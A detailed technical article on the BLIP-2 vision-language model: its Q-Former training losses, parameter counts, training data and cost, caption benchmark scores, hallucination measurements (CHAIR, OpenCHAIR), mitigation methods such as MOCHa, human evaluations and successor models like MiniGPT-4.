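In all three tasks, only the queries have cross-attention to the image, so caption tokens can get information about it only from the queries. The exact calculations below follow OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.multimodal.blip2.blip2_retriever*, an open-source reimplementation.

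**Contrastive learning** works like CLIP's training, except that the image has 32 vectors instead of one. The program shortens each query's output *z* and the caption's summary vector *t* and scales them to length 1. The similarity of image *i* and caption *j* is that of the best-matching query, and the loss compares true pairs with all false pairs in a batch of *N*:

$$s_{ij}=\max_{1\le k\le 32} z_i^{(k)}\cdot t_j$$

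$$L_{\text{contrastive}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the model matches an image to its caption, and the second how well it matches a caption to its image. Dividing the similarities by the temperature τ magnifies small differences between them. τ is a trained number that starts at 0.07. For example, a batch might contain just two photographs, a puppy on a couch and a dolphin at sea. If the best query for the puppy photograph has a similarity of 0.40 to its own caption and 0.19 to the dolphin caption, dividing by 0.07 gives 5.7 and 2.7. The true caption then gets a probability of 95%, and the first term contributes a loss of 0.05. If the two similarities were equal, the probability would be 50% and the loss 0.69. The code also sets the target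 for the true pair to about 90% rather than 100%.

The mask blocks attention between the queries and the caption here because a query with access to the caption would match it without using the image. The false pairs all come from the same batch, which holds 2,320 pairs with the smaller encoder. BLIP needed a second, slowly changing copy of the model to supply features for this loss. Li and colleagues could drop that copy because a frozen encoder leaves room for more pairs on each graphics processor (GPU).

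**Caption generation** trains the Q-Former to write the caption itself, one token after another:

$$L_{\text{generation}}=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l\mid Z,\,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})$$

Here *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>L</sub>* are the caption's tokens and *Z* is the queries after they have processed the image. To predict "couch" in "a puppy sleeps on a couch", the caption side can use the earlier words and what the queries hold. The loss therefore falls when the queries collect details that captions tend to mention, but not when they collect details that captions leave out.

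**Matching** is a yes-or-no decision on whether a caption fits an image. Each of the 32 query outputs goes through the same small classifier, and the program averages the 32 results into a probability *p*. Each batch supplies *N* true pairs, *N* captions with a wrong image and *N* images with a wrong caption:

$$L_{\text{matching}}=-\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{n=1}^{3N}\left[m_n\log p_n+(1-m_n)\log(1-p_n)\right]$$

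with *m<sub>n</sub>* equal to 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one. Wrong partners picked at random would make the task too easy, since almost nobody would confuse a puppy with an aeroplane. The program instead picks hard negatives, false partners with a high similarity in the contrastive step. If "a cat sleeps on a couch" has a similarity of 0.35 to the puppy photograph and "a plane takes off" has 0.10, the cat caption is about 36 times as likely to be chosen (e<sup>0.25/0.07</sup>). Matching thus gives the Q-Former practice on the kind of error that puts a false noun into an otherwise correct caption.

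Li and colleagues trained the model with and without the caption generation loss and measured how often it found the right COCO caption for an image on the first try. Adding the loss raised this rate from 84.5% to 85.4%, and the rate for finding the right image for a caption from 67.2% to 68.3%. These gains are small, and the test doesn't measure the accuracy of captions the model writes. Dai and colleagues' experiments on other captioners suggest that the generation loss may matter more there.

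### Stage two: attaching the language model

In the second stage, Li and colleagues connected the Q-Former to a frozen language model through the linear layer and continued training on the same captions. They used two families of language model, which need slightly different losses.

OPT, from Meta, is a decoder, a model that reads its input and continues it. Its loss is the ordinary next-word loss, with the visual tokens *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>32</sub> at the front:

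$$L_{\text{OPT}}=-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l\mid v_1,\dots,v_{32},\,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})$$

FlanT5, from Google, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer, and Google had already trained it to follow instructions. For this family the program splits each caption after some token *m*. The encoder reads the visual tokens and the first part, and the decoder has to produce the rest:

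$$L_{\text{FlanT5}}=-\sum_{l=m+1}^{L}\log p(y_l\mid v_1,\dots,v_{32},\,y_1,\dots,y_m;\;y_{m+1},\dots,y_{l-1})$$

With the caption "a brown dog sleeps on a couch", for instance, the encoder might receive "a brown dog" and the decoder would have to generate "sleeps on a couch". During training, the encoder therefore receives visual tokens followed by words, as it does when a user adds a prompt.

As in Frozen, the training signal passes backwards through the language model without changing it. But in BLIP-2, the Q-Former has already learned to extract caption-related information from images before this stage, so it mainly has to learn to put that information in a form the language model can use.

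The table gives each version's accuracy on VQAv2 questions, again with no training on the dataset, and the number of parameters trained in the second stage. Flamingo's figures are for its largest version.

| Image encoder | Language model | Trained parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | OPT, 2.7 billion | 104 million | 49.7% |
| ViT-g | OPT, 2.7 billion | 107 million | 52.3% |
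| ViT-g | OPT, 6.7 billion | 108 million | 52.6% |
| ViT-L | FlanT5-XL | 103 million | 62.3% |
| ViT-g | FlanT5-XL | 107 million | 63.0% |
| ViT-g | FlanT5-XXL, 11 billion | 108 million | 65.0% |
| Flamingo's own | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 10.2 billion | 56.3% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that BLIP-2 with the larger FlanT5 beat Flamingo by 8.7 percentage points with 54 times fewer trained parameters. The version with the smaller FlanT5 also beat Flamingo, but the versions with OPT scored below it. The choice of language model made a difference of 10 points or more, while the larger image encoder added at most 2.6. The test asked for answers of a few words, which is close to what Google had trained FlanT5 to do, so these results are better evidence of how well BLIP-2 follows instructions than of how well it recognises what is in a picture.

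### Why the paper has two parameter counts

Li and colleagues say that the Q-Former has 188 million parameters, but their table of question-answering results lists 103 to 108 million trained parameters for the complete models. The layer sizes that Li and colleagues published for the version with ViT-g explain most of the difference:

| Part of the Q-Former | Parameters | Needed to write captions with a language model |
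|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, 12 blocks | 28 million | yes |
| Cross-attention, 6 blocks | 20 million | yes |
| Feed-forward layers for the queries | 57 million | yes |
| Feed-forward layers for text | 57 million | no |
| Table of word and position vectors | 24 million | no |

The five parts total 186 million parameters, close to the stated 188 million. The parts needed with a language model total 105 million, and the linear layer adds two or three million, depending on the length of the language model's word vectors. This gives the 107 to 108 million listed for ViT-g. The totals for the smaller encoder are 103 and 104 million because its cross-attention matrices are narrower.

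Stage two drops the text parts because the language model writes the text. The GitHub user tongda, in *[BLIP2] BLIP2QFormerLayer is missing the self.intermediate parameter*, tried to train BLIP-2 from scratch with the Transformers library, but its version lacked the Q-Former's text path. Captioning worked without that path, but stage one was impossible. The comparison with Flamingo uses the larger parameter count. With 108 million parameters, the ratio would be 94 to 1 instead of 54 to 1.

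### Training data and cost

BLIP-2 was trained on the 129 million images that the group had assembled for BLIP. About 115 million come from LAION, a public collection of web images with their texts, and nearly all the rest come from three smaller web collections. Only a tiny share, from COCO and Visual Genome, have human-written captions.

BLIP-2 depends on machine-written captions for its web images, so the tests of CapFilt matter for it too. Li and colleagues compared BLIP models trained on 14 million images with either the original web texts or captions written and filtered by CapFilt. After fine-tuning on COCO, the models trained with CapFilt captions had a higher CIDEr score on nocaps (105.1, up from 102.2). Some of that gain could come from style, since the captioner had learned its wording from COCO. But they were also better at finding the right image for a caption in another dataset,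 Flickr30K (84.9%, up from 82.1%), which is harder to explain by style alone.

The filter rejected 25% of the machine-written captions when the captioner picked each word at random from the most likely ones, which together had 90% of the probability. It rejected 19% when the captioner searched for the most probable sentence. Random sampling still produced better training data, perhaps because its captions were more varied. The filter also worked better as a separate model. When it shared parameters with the captioner, it rejected only 8% of the captions and the CIDEr score on nocaps fell to 103.5, probably because it accepted the captioner's mistakes.

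For BLIP-2, Li and colleagues replaced BLIP's filter with a ranking. The large BLIP captioner generated ten captions for each web image, more than a billion in total. CLIP then ranked these and the original web text by similarity to the image, and Li and colleagues kept the top two for training. Each training step used one of the two, chosen at random.

The ranking always keeps two captions, even if all eleven are poor, whereas BLIP's filter could reject every text for an image. Since the BLIP captioner sometimes invents objects and CLIP's similarity often misses these errors, some of them must have ended up in BLIP-2's training data. The program also cropped images at random and flipped some from left to right, which can create further mismatches between image and caption. If a crop removes the couch from the puppy photograph, the caption still mentions the couch. Developers commonly vary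 images like this, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether it affects the captions.

Stage one took 250,000 steps, which covered the 129 million images a little more than three times with the larger encoder and 1,680 pairs per step. Stage two took 80,000 steps and covered them about once. Training the largest version, with ViT-g and FlanT5-XXL, took less than six days for stage one and less than three for stage two on a single machine with 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs. That is at most 144 GPU-days, compared with 23,040 chip-days for the largest Flamingo. The chips differ, so the ratio of 160 is only a rough guide. Neither figure includes training the frozen networks, and the BLIP-2 figure also excludes generating and ranking the captions.

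The caption scores in the BLIP-2 paper come from a model that was trained further on COCO's human captions, for five passes through the data. In this step the researchers updated the image encoder together with the Q-Former, about 1.1 billion parameters in all, and kept only the language model frozen. The scores therefore don't show how well the fully frozen design writes captions. The researchers also enlarged the images to 364 pixels, so the encoder produces 677 vectors instead of 257. The Q-Former still reduces them to 32, which hold about one fortieth as many numbers. Every caption starts from the prompt "a photo of".

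### Whether stage one is essential

Frozen and Flamingo trained their new parts only by predicting text. Li and colleagues argue that this is not enough to connect two frozen networks, and that BLIP-2 works because of stage one. When they trained versions without stage one, accuracy on VQAv2 questions was much lower with both families of language model. With OPT, accuracy also fell as training went on, which they describe as catastrophic forgetting.

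OPT's parameters were frozen, so OPT itself cannot have forgotten anything. Only the visual tokens in front of the question changed. Frozen's test with black images shows that a trained soft prompt can change what a frozen language model writes even when the prompt carries no information about an image. Similarly, a Q-Former trained only on captions might learn tokens that push OPT towards writing a caption whatever the user asks. OPT's answers would then get worse while its captions stayed the same or improved. BLIP-2's test can't rule this out because it measured only question answering.

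Skipping stage one also removes 250,000 of the 330,000 training steps, so some of the drop in performance may come from shorter training rather than from the missing contrastive and matching tasks. The test is good evidence that stage one helps BLIP-2 answer questions at this scale, but weaker evidence that captioning needs such a stage, or that a larger connector trained on more data would. Flamingo trained its new parts without such a stage, though it had 54 times as many trainable parameters and far more training data.

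### Limits that the developers reported

Flamingo improves when the prompt contains a few worked examples, such as images with questions and answers, but BLIP-2 did not improve on VQAv2 when Li and colleagues tried this. They attribute the result to the training data, in which each sample has only one image and one text, so the model never learns how several pairs relate. A test of the smallest Flamingo model fits this explanation. When Alayrac and colleagues removed web pages that mix several images with text from its training data, its CIDEr score on COCO with four examples fell from 86.5 to 54.1, a larger drop than they got from removing any other part of the data.

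The 32 visual tokens for an image are also the same whatever the user asks. For question answering, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a version whose Q-Former receives the question along with the queries, so that its cross-attention can pick out the relevant parts of the image. The captioning version's Q-Former doesn't receive a question.

The researchers also list errors that come from the language model. In their examples, BLIP-2 attributed a quotation to the wrong person, gave advice that ignored the weather in the picture and failed to recognise an iPhone 14, which was new at the time. They warn that BLIP-2 can repeat offensive language, social bias or private information from the language model's training text. Alayrac and colleagues had warned that the language model's learned tendencies may contribute to Flamingo's occasional hallucinations, a risk more relevant to captioning. BLIP-2 uses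 a language model in the same way, but its developers scored its captions with BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE, none of which uses the image.

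## 2023 to 2024: how accurate BLIP-2's one-sentence captions are

BLIP-2 scored higher than earlier systems on the usual caption metrics, and only about one in forty of its COCO captions named an object that was not in the photograph. That count covers just 80 kinds of object, and the rate is several times higher with thousands of kinds and less ordinary scenes. In comparisons, people usually preferred longer captions to BLIP-2's.

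### Scores on nocaps and COCO

Li and colleagues reported captioning scores for three versions of BLIP-2, all with the larger image encoder, ViT-g. They had trained these versions further on COCO's human captions, updating 1.1 billion parameters, including those of the image encoder. The table compares the three versions' CIDEr scores with those of two earlier captioners and of the human captions that Agrawal and colleagues collected. The nocaps columns cover the 4,500 validation images, and the last column covers the usual 5,000 COCO test images.

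| | nocaps, familiar objects | nocaps, mixed | nocaps, unfamiliar objects | nocaps, all | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL | 103.1 | 96.1 | 88.3 | 95.5 | 129.3 |
| BLIP | 114.9 | 112.1 | 115.3 | 113.2 | 136.7 |
| BLIP-2, OPT 2.7 billion | 123.0 | 117.8 | 123.4 | 119.7 | 145.8 |
| BLIP-2, OPT 6.7 billion | 123.7 | 119.2 | 124.4 | 121.0 | 145.2 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 123.7 | 120.2 | 124.8 | 121.6 | 144.5 |
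| People | 84.4 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 87.1 | – |

The best version of BLIP-2 beat BLIP by 8.4 points on nocaps. None of the models in the table had the extra training on CIDEr itself that lifted Microsoft's VIVO above the human score in 2020. FlanT5 had beaten OPT by 10 points or more on questions about images, but the choice of language model made little difference to captioning. The three versions of BLIP-2 scored within two points of each other on both datasets, seemingly because a language model needs little more than ordinary English to write a ten-word caption.

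On nocaps, BLIP-2 scored about the same on familiar and unfamiliar objects, whereas VinVL scored 15 points lower on the unfamiliar ones. But "unfamiliar" means rare or absent in COCO's captions, and BLIP-2 had also trained on 129 million images, most of them from the web. Agrawal and colleagues designed nocaps for models that learn to caption from COCO alone. They asked entrants not to train on other human-written captions and opened a separate leaderboard for those who did. BLIP-2's similar scores therefore show that it had learned the names of many more things than COCO covers, but they give little evidence of how it would describe an object absent from its training data.

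The best version also scored 34.5 points more than people. Unlike VIVO, it scored higher than people on SPICE too, 15.8 to 14.2. As with the earlier captioners, these scores show that its captions were closer to the reference captions, not that they were more accurate. VinVL also outscored people on both measures in 2021, but raters judged the human captions better.

Salesforce also released versions that had only the two stages of pre-training, and those score much lower. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) measured 104.5 on nocaps for the version with FlanT5-XL, 17 points below the same model after COCO training, and 98.4 for the version with the larger FlanT5-XXL. They also trained two versions with Vicuna, another language model that follows instructions, which scored 107.5 with 7 billion parameters and 103.9 with 13 billion. With both FlanT5 and Vicuna, the version with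 the larger language model scored lower.

Some of the 17-point gap probably reflects style. Agrawal and colleagues collected the nocaps captions in much the same way as COCO's and expected little difference in sentence structure, so a model trained on COCO writes the kind of sentence that scores well on nocaps. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from naming the wrong things, because CIDEr doesn't distinguish a wrong noun from an unusual one.

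### Invented objects on COCO

Li and colleagues did not measure hallucination, but Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) did in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, for the COCO-trained version of BLIP-2 with the smaller OPT language model. One of its captions reads "A group of people jumping on a skateboard", but the photograph shows people jumping on a flight of stairs, with no skateboard. The table gives the model's rates on CHAIR and on OpenCHAIR, a broader test by the same researchers.

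| | CIDEr on COCO | Invented objects (CHAIR-i) | Captions with one (CHAIR-s) | Invented objects (OpenCHAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base | 87.5 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| BLIP-large | 138.4 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 19.2% |
| BLIP-2, OPT 2.7 billion | 144.3 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

BLIP-2 had the lowest rate in every column. On 5,000 photographs, its rate of 2.6% comes to about 130 captions, against 175 for BLIP-large. The two versions of BLIP again show that CIDEr is only loosely related to accuracy. BLIP-base scored 51 points lower than BLIP-large on CIDEr but invented objects slightly less often on two of the three measures.

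These figures can't be compared with the CHAIR rates from earlier years. Dai, Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that 8.8% of BLIP-large's COCO captions contained an invented object, while Ben-Kish and colleagues got 3.5% for a model of the same name on the same kind of test. That difference is much larger than the one between BLIP and BLIP-2. The two teams may have used different trained copies of the model, different settings for generating captions or different versions of the counting program. BLIP-2 invented fewer listed objects than BLIP did under the same conditions, but we can't conclude that the rate fell from nearly 9% to under 3% in a year.

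### OpenCHAIR, a test with 2,400 kinds of object

CHAIR checks only COCO's 80 object types and groups many words under each type. In one example, BLIP-2 listed scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat, but CHAIR checked only the scissors. In another, a model called a goose a duck, and CHAIR did not count this as an error because it groups both words under "bird".

Ben-Kish and colleagues wanted to check any object a caption might mention. People would have had to label thousands of kinds of object in photographs, so the researchers worked in the opposite direction, writing the descriptions first and making pictures to match:

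1. They collected the concrete nouns in COCO's human captions and had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, rewrite the captions with different objects.
2. They kept the rewritten captions that contained rare objects and gave them as examples to a second version of Llama-2, which wrote 5,000 new captions in the same style.
3. Stable Diffusion XL, a program that makes pictures from text, generated one image for each caption.
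4. The researchers looked through the results and removed the 3% in which the image and caption didn't match or the quality was poor.

The captions name about 2,400 kinds of object, including corkscrews, pine cones and wheelchairs. More than half of these kinds appear three times or fewer.

OpenCHAIR tests a captioner by running it on each image and extracting the concrete nouns from its caption. For each noun, it prompts Llama-2 to answer whether an image with the caption the image came from contains that object. The rate of invented objects is the share of "no" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers, leaving out the fewer than 2% of objects for which Llama-2 gave neither answer. If an image came from the caption "a child playing the drums" and a captioner describes it as "a man playing the guitar", OpenCHAIR counts two invented objects, the man and the guitar. CHAIR counts none, because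 it treats "man" and "child" as the same type and has no entry for guitars.

### How much of the tenfold gap is real

CHAIR counts 1.7% of the objects BLIP-2 mentions as hallucinated, and OpenCHAIR counts 17.0%. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked both benchmarks by judging 428 objects per captioner on each by hand. The table compares the automatic verdicts with the human ones.

| Benchmark and captioner | Real, accepted | Real, flagged as invented | Invented, flagged | Invented, accepted | Balanced accuracy |
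|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, BLIP-2 | 416 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.774 |
| CHAIR, BLIP-large | 413 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.844 |
| OpenCHAIR, BLIP-2 | 332 | 42 | 54 | 0 | 0.944 |
| OpenCHAIR, BLIP-large | 353 | 44 | 31 | 0 | 0.945 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real objects that the benchmark accepts and the share of invented objects that it flags. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because nearly all the objects are real. A program that accepted everything would be correct about 98% of the time on COCO, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

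The main text of the paper gives 0.945 for BLIP-2 on OpenCHAIR and 0.844 on CHAIR. The appendix counts used in the table above produce those figures for BLIP-large instead, so one set of labels is probably swapped. OpenCHAIR does better either way. It flagged every invented object in the sample for both models, while CHAIR missed four of nine for one model and four of thirteen for the other.

But OpenCHAIR also flags many objects that are in the image. In a hand check, 42 of the 96 objects flagged for one model (44%) were there, as were 44 of the 75 flagged for the other (59%). If these shares hold for the whole benchmark, BLIP-2's true rate of invented objects is between 7% and 10% of mentioned objects, not 17%. The same check found that 2% to 3% of the objects in the CHAIR test were invented, so the rate on OpenCHAIR would be about two to five times the rate on CHAIR. These estimates are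 rough because they rest on a few dozen invented objects for OpenCHAIR and about ten for CHAIR.

The false alarms come mainly from OpenCHAIR's reliance on the sentence that generated the image, which never mentions everything in the picture. If the child with the drums sits in front of a curtain and a captioner mentions the curtain, Llama-2 is likely to answer that it isn't there. CHAIR has better evidence because it accepts an object if any of five human captions or COCO's own labels include it. Images that failed to follow their captions matter less. The researchers ran the test with and without the 3% they had removed, and the results hardly changed.

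The remaining gap has several possible causes. BLIP-2 may simply be worse at recognising corkscrews than dogs. It was also trained on COCO's captions, which may have made it more accurate on photographs like COCO's. Some of the extra errors misname something that is in the image, such as the goose it called a duck, and these mislead a reader less than describing an object that isn't there. Ben-Kish and colleagues also acknowledge that captioners may behave differently on generated images than on photographs. A user with ordinary photographs should probably expect a rate near the COCO figure for common objects and a higher one for uncommon objects.

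### MOCHa, LURE and other attempts to reduce the errors

Ben-Kish and colleagues also proposed a remedy, MOCHa. Like the earlier training on CIDEr, it is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for captions it writes, but the reward is different. For a generated caption *ĉ*, a human reference *c* and an image *i*, the reward is

$$r(\hat c;c,i)=\alpha\,r_f(\hat c;c)+(1-\alpha)\,r_a(\hat c;c)+\beta\,K(\hat c;i)$$

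The fidelity term *r<sub>f</sub>* is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the caption contradicts the reference according to BART, a text model trained to recognise contradictions. The result is averaged over all the references for the image. The adequacy term *r<sub>a</sub>* uses BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, and rewards a caption for covering what the reference covers. The last term discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour:

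$$K(\hat c;i)=-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat c\mid i)}{\pi_0(\hat c\mid i)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives the caption, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model gives it. The researchers set α to 0.5 and β between 0.004 and 0.06.

Suppose a caption has a 20% chance of contradicting the references and an adequacy of 0.4. Its fidelity is 0.6, so the first two terms add up to 0.5. If training has doubled the caption's probability, *K* is −0.69, and with a β of 0.01 the reward drops by only 0.007. If the probability has increased a hundredfold, the reward drops by 0.046.

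At each step, MOCHa generates ten captions for each of ten images and rewards each caption according to how much better it is than the others for the same image. For BLIP-2, it trains small extra matrices inside the attention layers of the language model, which was the only part that BLIP-2's developers had kept frozen throughout.

Tests on BLIP-large show why the reward needs all three terms:

| Reward | CIDEr | CHAIR-s |
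|---|---|---|
| No MOCHa training | 138.4 | 3.5% |
| All three terms | 139.6 | 3.1% |
| Without fidelity | 142.3 | 4.4% |
| Without adequacy | 132.9 | 2.3% |
| Without the limit on drift | 98.9 | 1.9% |

The version that invented the fewest objects had learned to write vague captions. For a photograph that a person had described as a giraffe grazing on a tree among other wildlife, it wrote "some giraffes in the field". With all three terms, the caption was "a giraffe eating leaves from a tree in a field".

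For BLIP-2 the gain was small. The next table compares MOCHa with two other methods that the researchers applied to the same model.

| | CIDEr | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 144.3 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| With MOCHa | 144.3 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 16.6% |
| With TLC-A | 143.5 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| With LURE | 0.0 | 12.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% |

MOCHa lowered the OpenCHAIR rate by 0.4 percentage points, or 2.4% of its original value. In the paper's other tables, the relative improvement for BLIP-2 is also modest, ranging from 2.7% to 7.3% depending on which language model did the checking and which images were included. About half of the flagged objects are really in the image, so MOCHa may be lowering the rate partly by removing correct details that the reference captions don't mention.

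TLC-A works during caption generation, by avoiding COCO's object names when the model's confidence in them is low. It did better than MOCHa on CHAIR, which uses the same list of 80 object types, but left the OpenCHAIR rate unchanged. A method can evidently reduce errors on those 80 types without making the model more accurate about anything else.

LURE, a separate model that revises finished captions, raised the share of mentioned objects that are invented from 1.7% to 12.1% when applied to BLIP-2's captions. Longer texts contain more invented objects because they mention more, but this is a rate per object, so the added objects were also less reliable. LURE's developers trained it on long, detailed descriptions. In one case it received a BLIP caption about a woman standing in a kitchen, with a doubtful object masked out and an instruction to remove anything not in the picture. It returned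 a paragraph with a smiling woman, sushi, pasta, cucumbers and a couple of apples. Ben-Kish and colleagues point out that LURE was not made for one-sentence captions. The result is a reason for caution about using it on them, but doesn't show how it performs on the long descriptions it was designed for.

### What people thought of the captions

Most human evaluations of BLIP-2 come from researchers who were testing longer descriptions. In *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built ChatCaptioner, in which ChatGPT asks BLIP-2 questions about an image and then summarizes the answers. They used the largest BLIP-2, with FlanT5-XXL. For each of 300 images, Mechanical Turk workers picked the most informative caption from a set that included a fake one to catch careless workers.

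| Share of votes | COCO, 100 photographs | WikiArt, 100 artworks | Web, 100 images | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference caption | 26% | 14% | 8.5% | 16.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 21% | 12.5% | 23% | 18.8% |
| ChatCaptioner | 53% | 73.5% | 68.5% | 65% |

BLIP-2's small overall lead over the reference captions comes entirely from the web images, whose references are cleaned-up text from web pages that nobody wrote as full descriptions. On COCO, where people wrote the references to describe the images, the human captions got 26% of the votes and BLIP-2 got 21%, a gap too small to separate the two with 100 images. The workers voted on how informative the captions were, so these results don't measure accuracy.

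Zhu and colleagues also measured how many objects the captions left out. People had labelled 1,154 objects in 200 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, or nearly six per photograph. BLIP-2's captions named 383 of them (33%), about two per photograph, while ChatCaptioner named 586 (51%). A ten-word sentence can't comfortably name six objects, and COCO's instructions had told caption writers to leave out unimportant details. BLIP-2's low figure is due as much to the kind of caption it learned to write as to what it can recognise, since the same model named about 50% more objects when ChatCaptioner asked it questions.

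In *Visual Fact Checker* (CVPR 2024), Ge, Zeng and colleagues criticise BLIP-2 on the same grounds, writing that it often produces "overly succinct captions that neglect essential visual information". Their system combines the captions of two other models, uses an object detector to check each object, and has a language model delete those that the detector didn't find. They compared its captions for 100 COCO images with those of five rivals, including BLIP-2. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair on correctness, detail and fluency together, for a total of 1,500 judgments. The workers preferred the longer, checked captions over every rival, on 58% to 100% of the images. Because the three qualities went into a single vote, a caption could lose for being short even if it was entirely correct.

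Ge and colleagues also compared BLIP-2's captions with human ones on 5,000 COCO images, using two automatic scores. The first was CLIPScore, here the plain similarity between image and caption on a scale of 0 to 100. For the second, they generated a picture from each caption with Stable Diffusion XL and used CLIP to measure how closely it resembled the original photograph. BLIP-2 scored slightly below the human captions on both, with 30.1 against 30.4 on the first and 70.8 against 71.2 on the second. This suggests that its captions carry about as much information as one COCO writer's. However, both scores favour longer texts. LLaVA-1.5, which writes detailed descriptions, scored above the human captions on both, although one of its captions described several people in the background of a photograph who weren't there.

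The largest collection of ratings is Polaris, described in *Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024). It contains 131,020 judgments from 550 people on captions by ten models, including BLIP-2 with FlanT5 and with OPT. About eight people rated each caption from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. The researchers used the ratings to train a new automatic score, also called Polos, rather than to rank the captioners. CIDEr and CLIPScore agreed with the raters about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.521 and 0.523, where 1 is perfect agreement. Polos reached 0.578. The researchers also examined 100 captions whose Polos scores were badly wrong. The most common error, in 29 cases, was too high a score for a caption that lacked detail, which is BLIP-2's main weakness. In another 22, the score was too high for a caption with incorrect details.

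None of these studies had people check how often BLIP-2's own one-sentence captions were wrong, and crowd workers may not be reliable judges of that. For *ALOHa* (2024), researchers first hired Mechanical Turk workers to mark the invented words in a test set of 490 captions, but the quality was too low, so they used trained experts instead. The votes in the other studies are therefore better evidence of which captions people like than of which ones are accurate.

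### Counts, relations, text and assumptions about people

CHAIR and OpenCHAIR check only which objects a caption mentions, so they miss errors in number, position or action. The contradiction test in MOCHa's reward catches some of these errors. BART gave BLIP-2's COCO captions an average 21% probability of contradicting a reference, compared with 24% for BLIP-large. These figures aren't error rates, because two true captions can appear to contradict each other when they describe different parts of a scene. The *ALOHa* test set is more exact because experts marked wrong actions and numbers as well as wrong objects. However, its captions come from BLIP, OFA, ChatCaptioner and one other system, and BLIP-2 contributed only by answering ChatGPT's questions in ChatCaptioner.

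BLIP-2 has also been tested with questions, which measure whether it can recognise something but not how often its captions get it wrong. Dai, Li and colleagues tested the pre-trained versions on VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about the relative positions of things in an image. Guessing would give 50%. BLIP-2 scored 60.5% with FlanT5-XL and 68.2% with FlanT5-XXL, while the two Vicuna versions scored 50.0% and 50.9%. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images such as signs and labels, the FlanT5 versions answered 43% and 44% of questions correctly. For datasets like TextVQA, the researchers added words found by a separate text-recognition program to the instructions, so BLIP-2's own reading may be worse than these scores suggest. Captions that describe relative positions or quote signs deserve much less trust than captions that name an object such as a dog.

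Zhu and colleagues had people check BLIP-2's answers to ChatGPT's questions about details that a short caption leaves out. About 67% of the answers were correct overall, 64% for COCO photographs and 73% for artworks. Four people judged each image. They rated 81% of ChatCaptioner's final captions as correct and traced 94% of the faulty ones to a wrong answer from BLIP-2.

BLIP-2 also tended to answer when the picture didn't contain the answer. It described the owner of two hands as a young man, though the image showed only the hands, and it identified an unrecognisable shop as a gas station. When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to admit uncertainty, BLIP-2 expressed uncertainty in both cases. Across 1,800 questions about 200 web images, it did so for 147, or 8%. People judged 88 of those impossible to answer from the image. Another 30 were answerable, but BLIP-2 would have got them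 wrong, so the instruction prevented 118 bad answers. Most mistakes probably still came without any warning, since a third of BLIP-2's answers in the other test were wrong.

The guess about the hands assumes a gender and an age. CHAIR can't detect this kind of error because it counts "man" and "woman" as the same object. *Women Wearing Lipstick* (2023) found 695 references to men and 356 to women in BLIP-2's captions, almost the same two-to-one ratio as in BLIP's. The ratio alone doesn't prove that the captions are wrong, because the photographs may show more men than women.

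*See or Guess* (2024) tested how often BLIP describes women as men. The researchers trained the model on captioned Flickr30k photographs, with about five captions describing males for every one describing females, and reversed the ratio in the test set. The model described women as men in 283 of 2,034 test images, or 13.9%. The imbalance was deliberately extreme, so the rate for an ordinary BLIP or BLIP-2 is probably lower. But Flickr30k's own captions are also imbalanced, with 9,893 that mention men or boys and 5,963 that mention women or girls.

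## 2023 to 2026: what later models kept and dropped from BLIP-2's design

Most open vision-language models since BLIP-2 have kept its layout, in which a small connector joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. But their developers usually replaced the Q-Former with a simpler connector, gave the language model hundreds of visual tokens instead of 32, and trained the language model too.

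### MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP

In April 2023, the group that had built ChatCaptioner released *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which was based directly on BLIP-2. They connected BLIP-2's image encoder and trained Q-Former to Vicuna and froze all three. They trained only the linear layer between the Q-Former and Vicuna, a single matrix with a few million parameters. Training took about 10 hours on four A100 GPUs and covered 5 million image-text pairs.

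The resulting model often repeated itself or broke off mid-sentence. To fix this, the team had it describe 5,000 images in detail, used ChatGPT to repair the descriptions, and kept about 3,500 after checking them by hand. Seven more minutes of training on these cut the failure rate for detailed descriptions of 100 COCO images from 35% to 2%. BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL still wrote short answers after the same extra training, so MiniGPT-4's longer texts seem to come mainly from Vicuna.

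ChatGPT judged that 66.2% of MiniGPT-4's COCO captions covered every object and relation in a human reference caption, against 27.5% of BLIP-2's. It compared only the texts, so these figures measure coverage and not accuracy. On A-OKVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that need outside knowledge, MiniGPT-4 answered 58.2% correctly, against 80.2% for BLIP-2.

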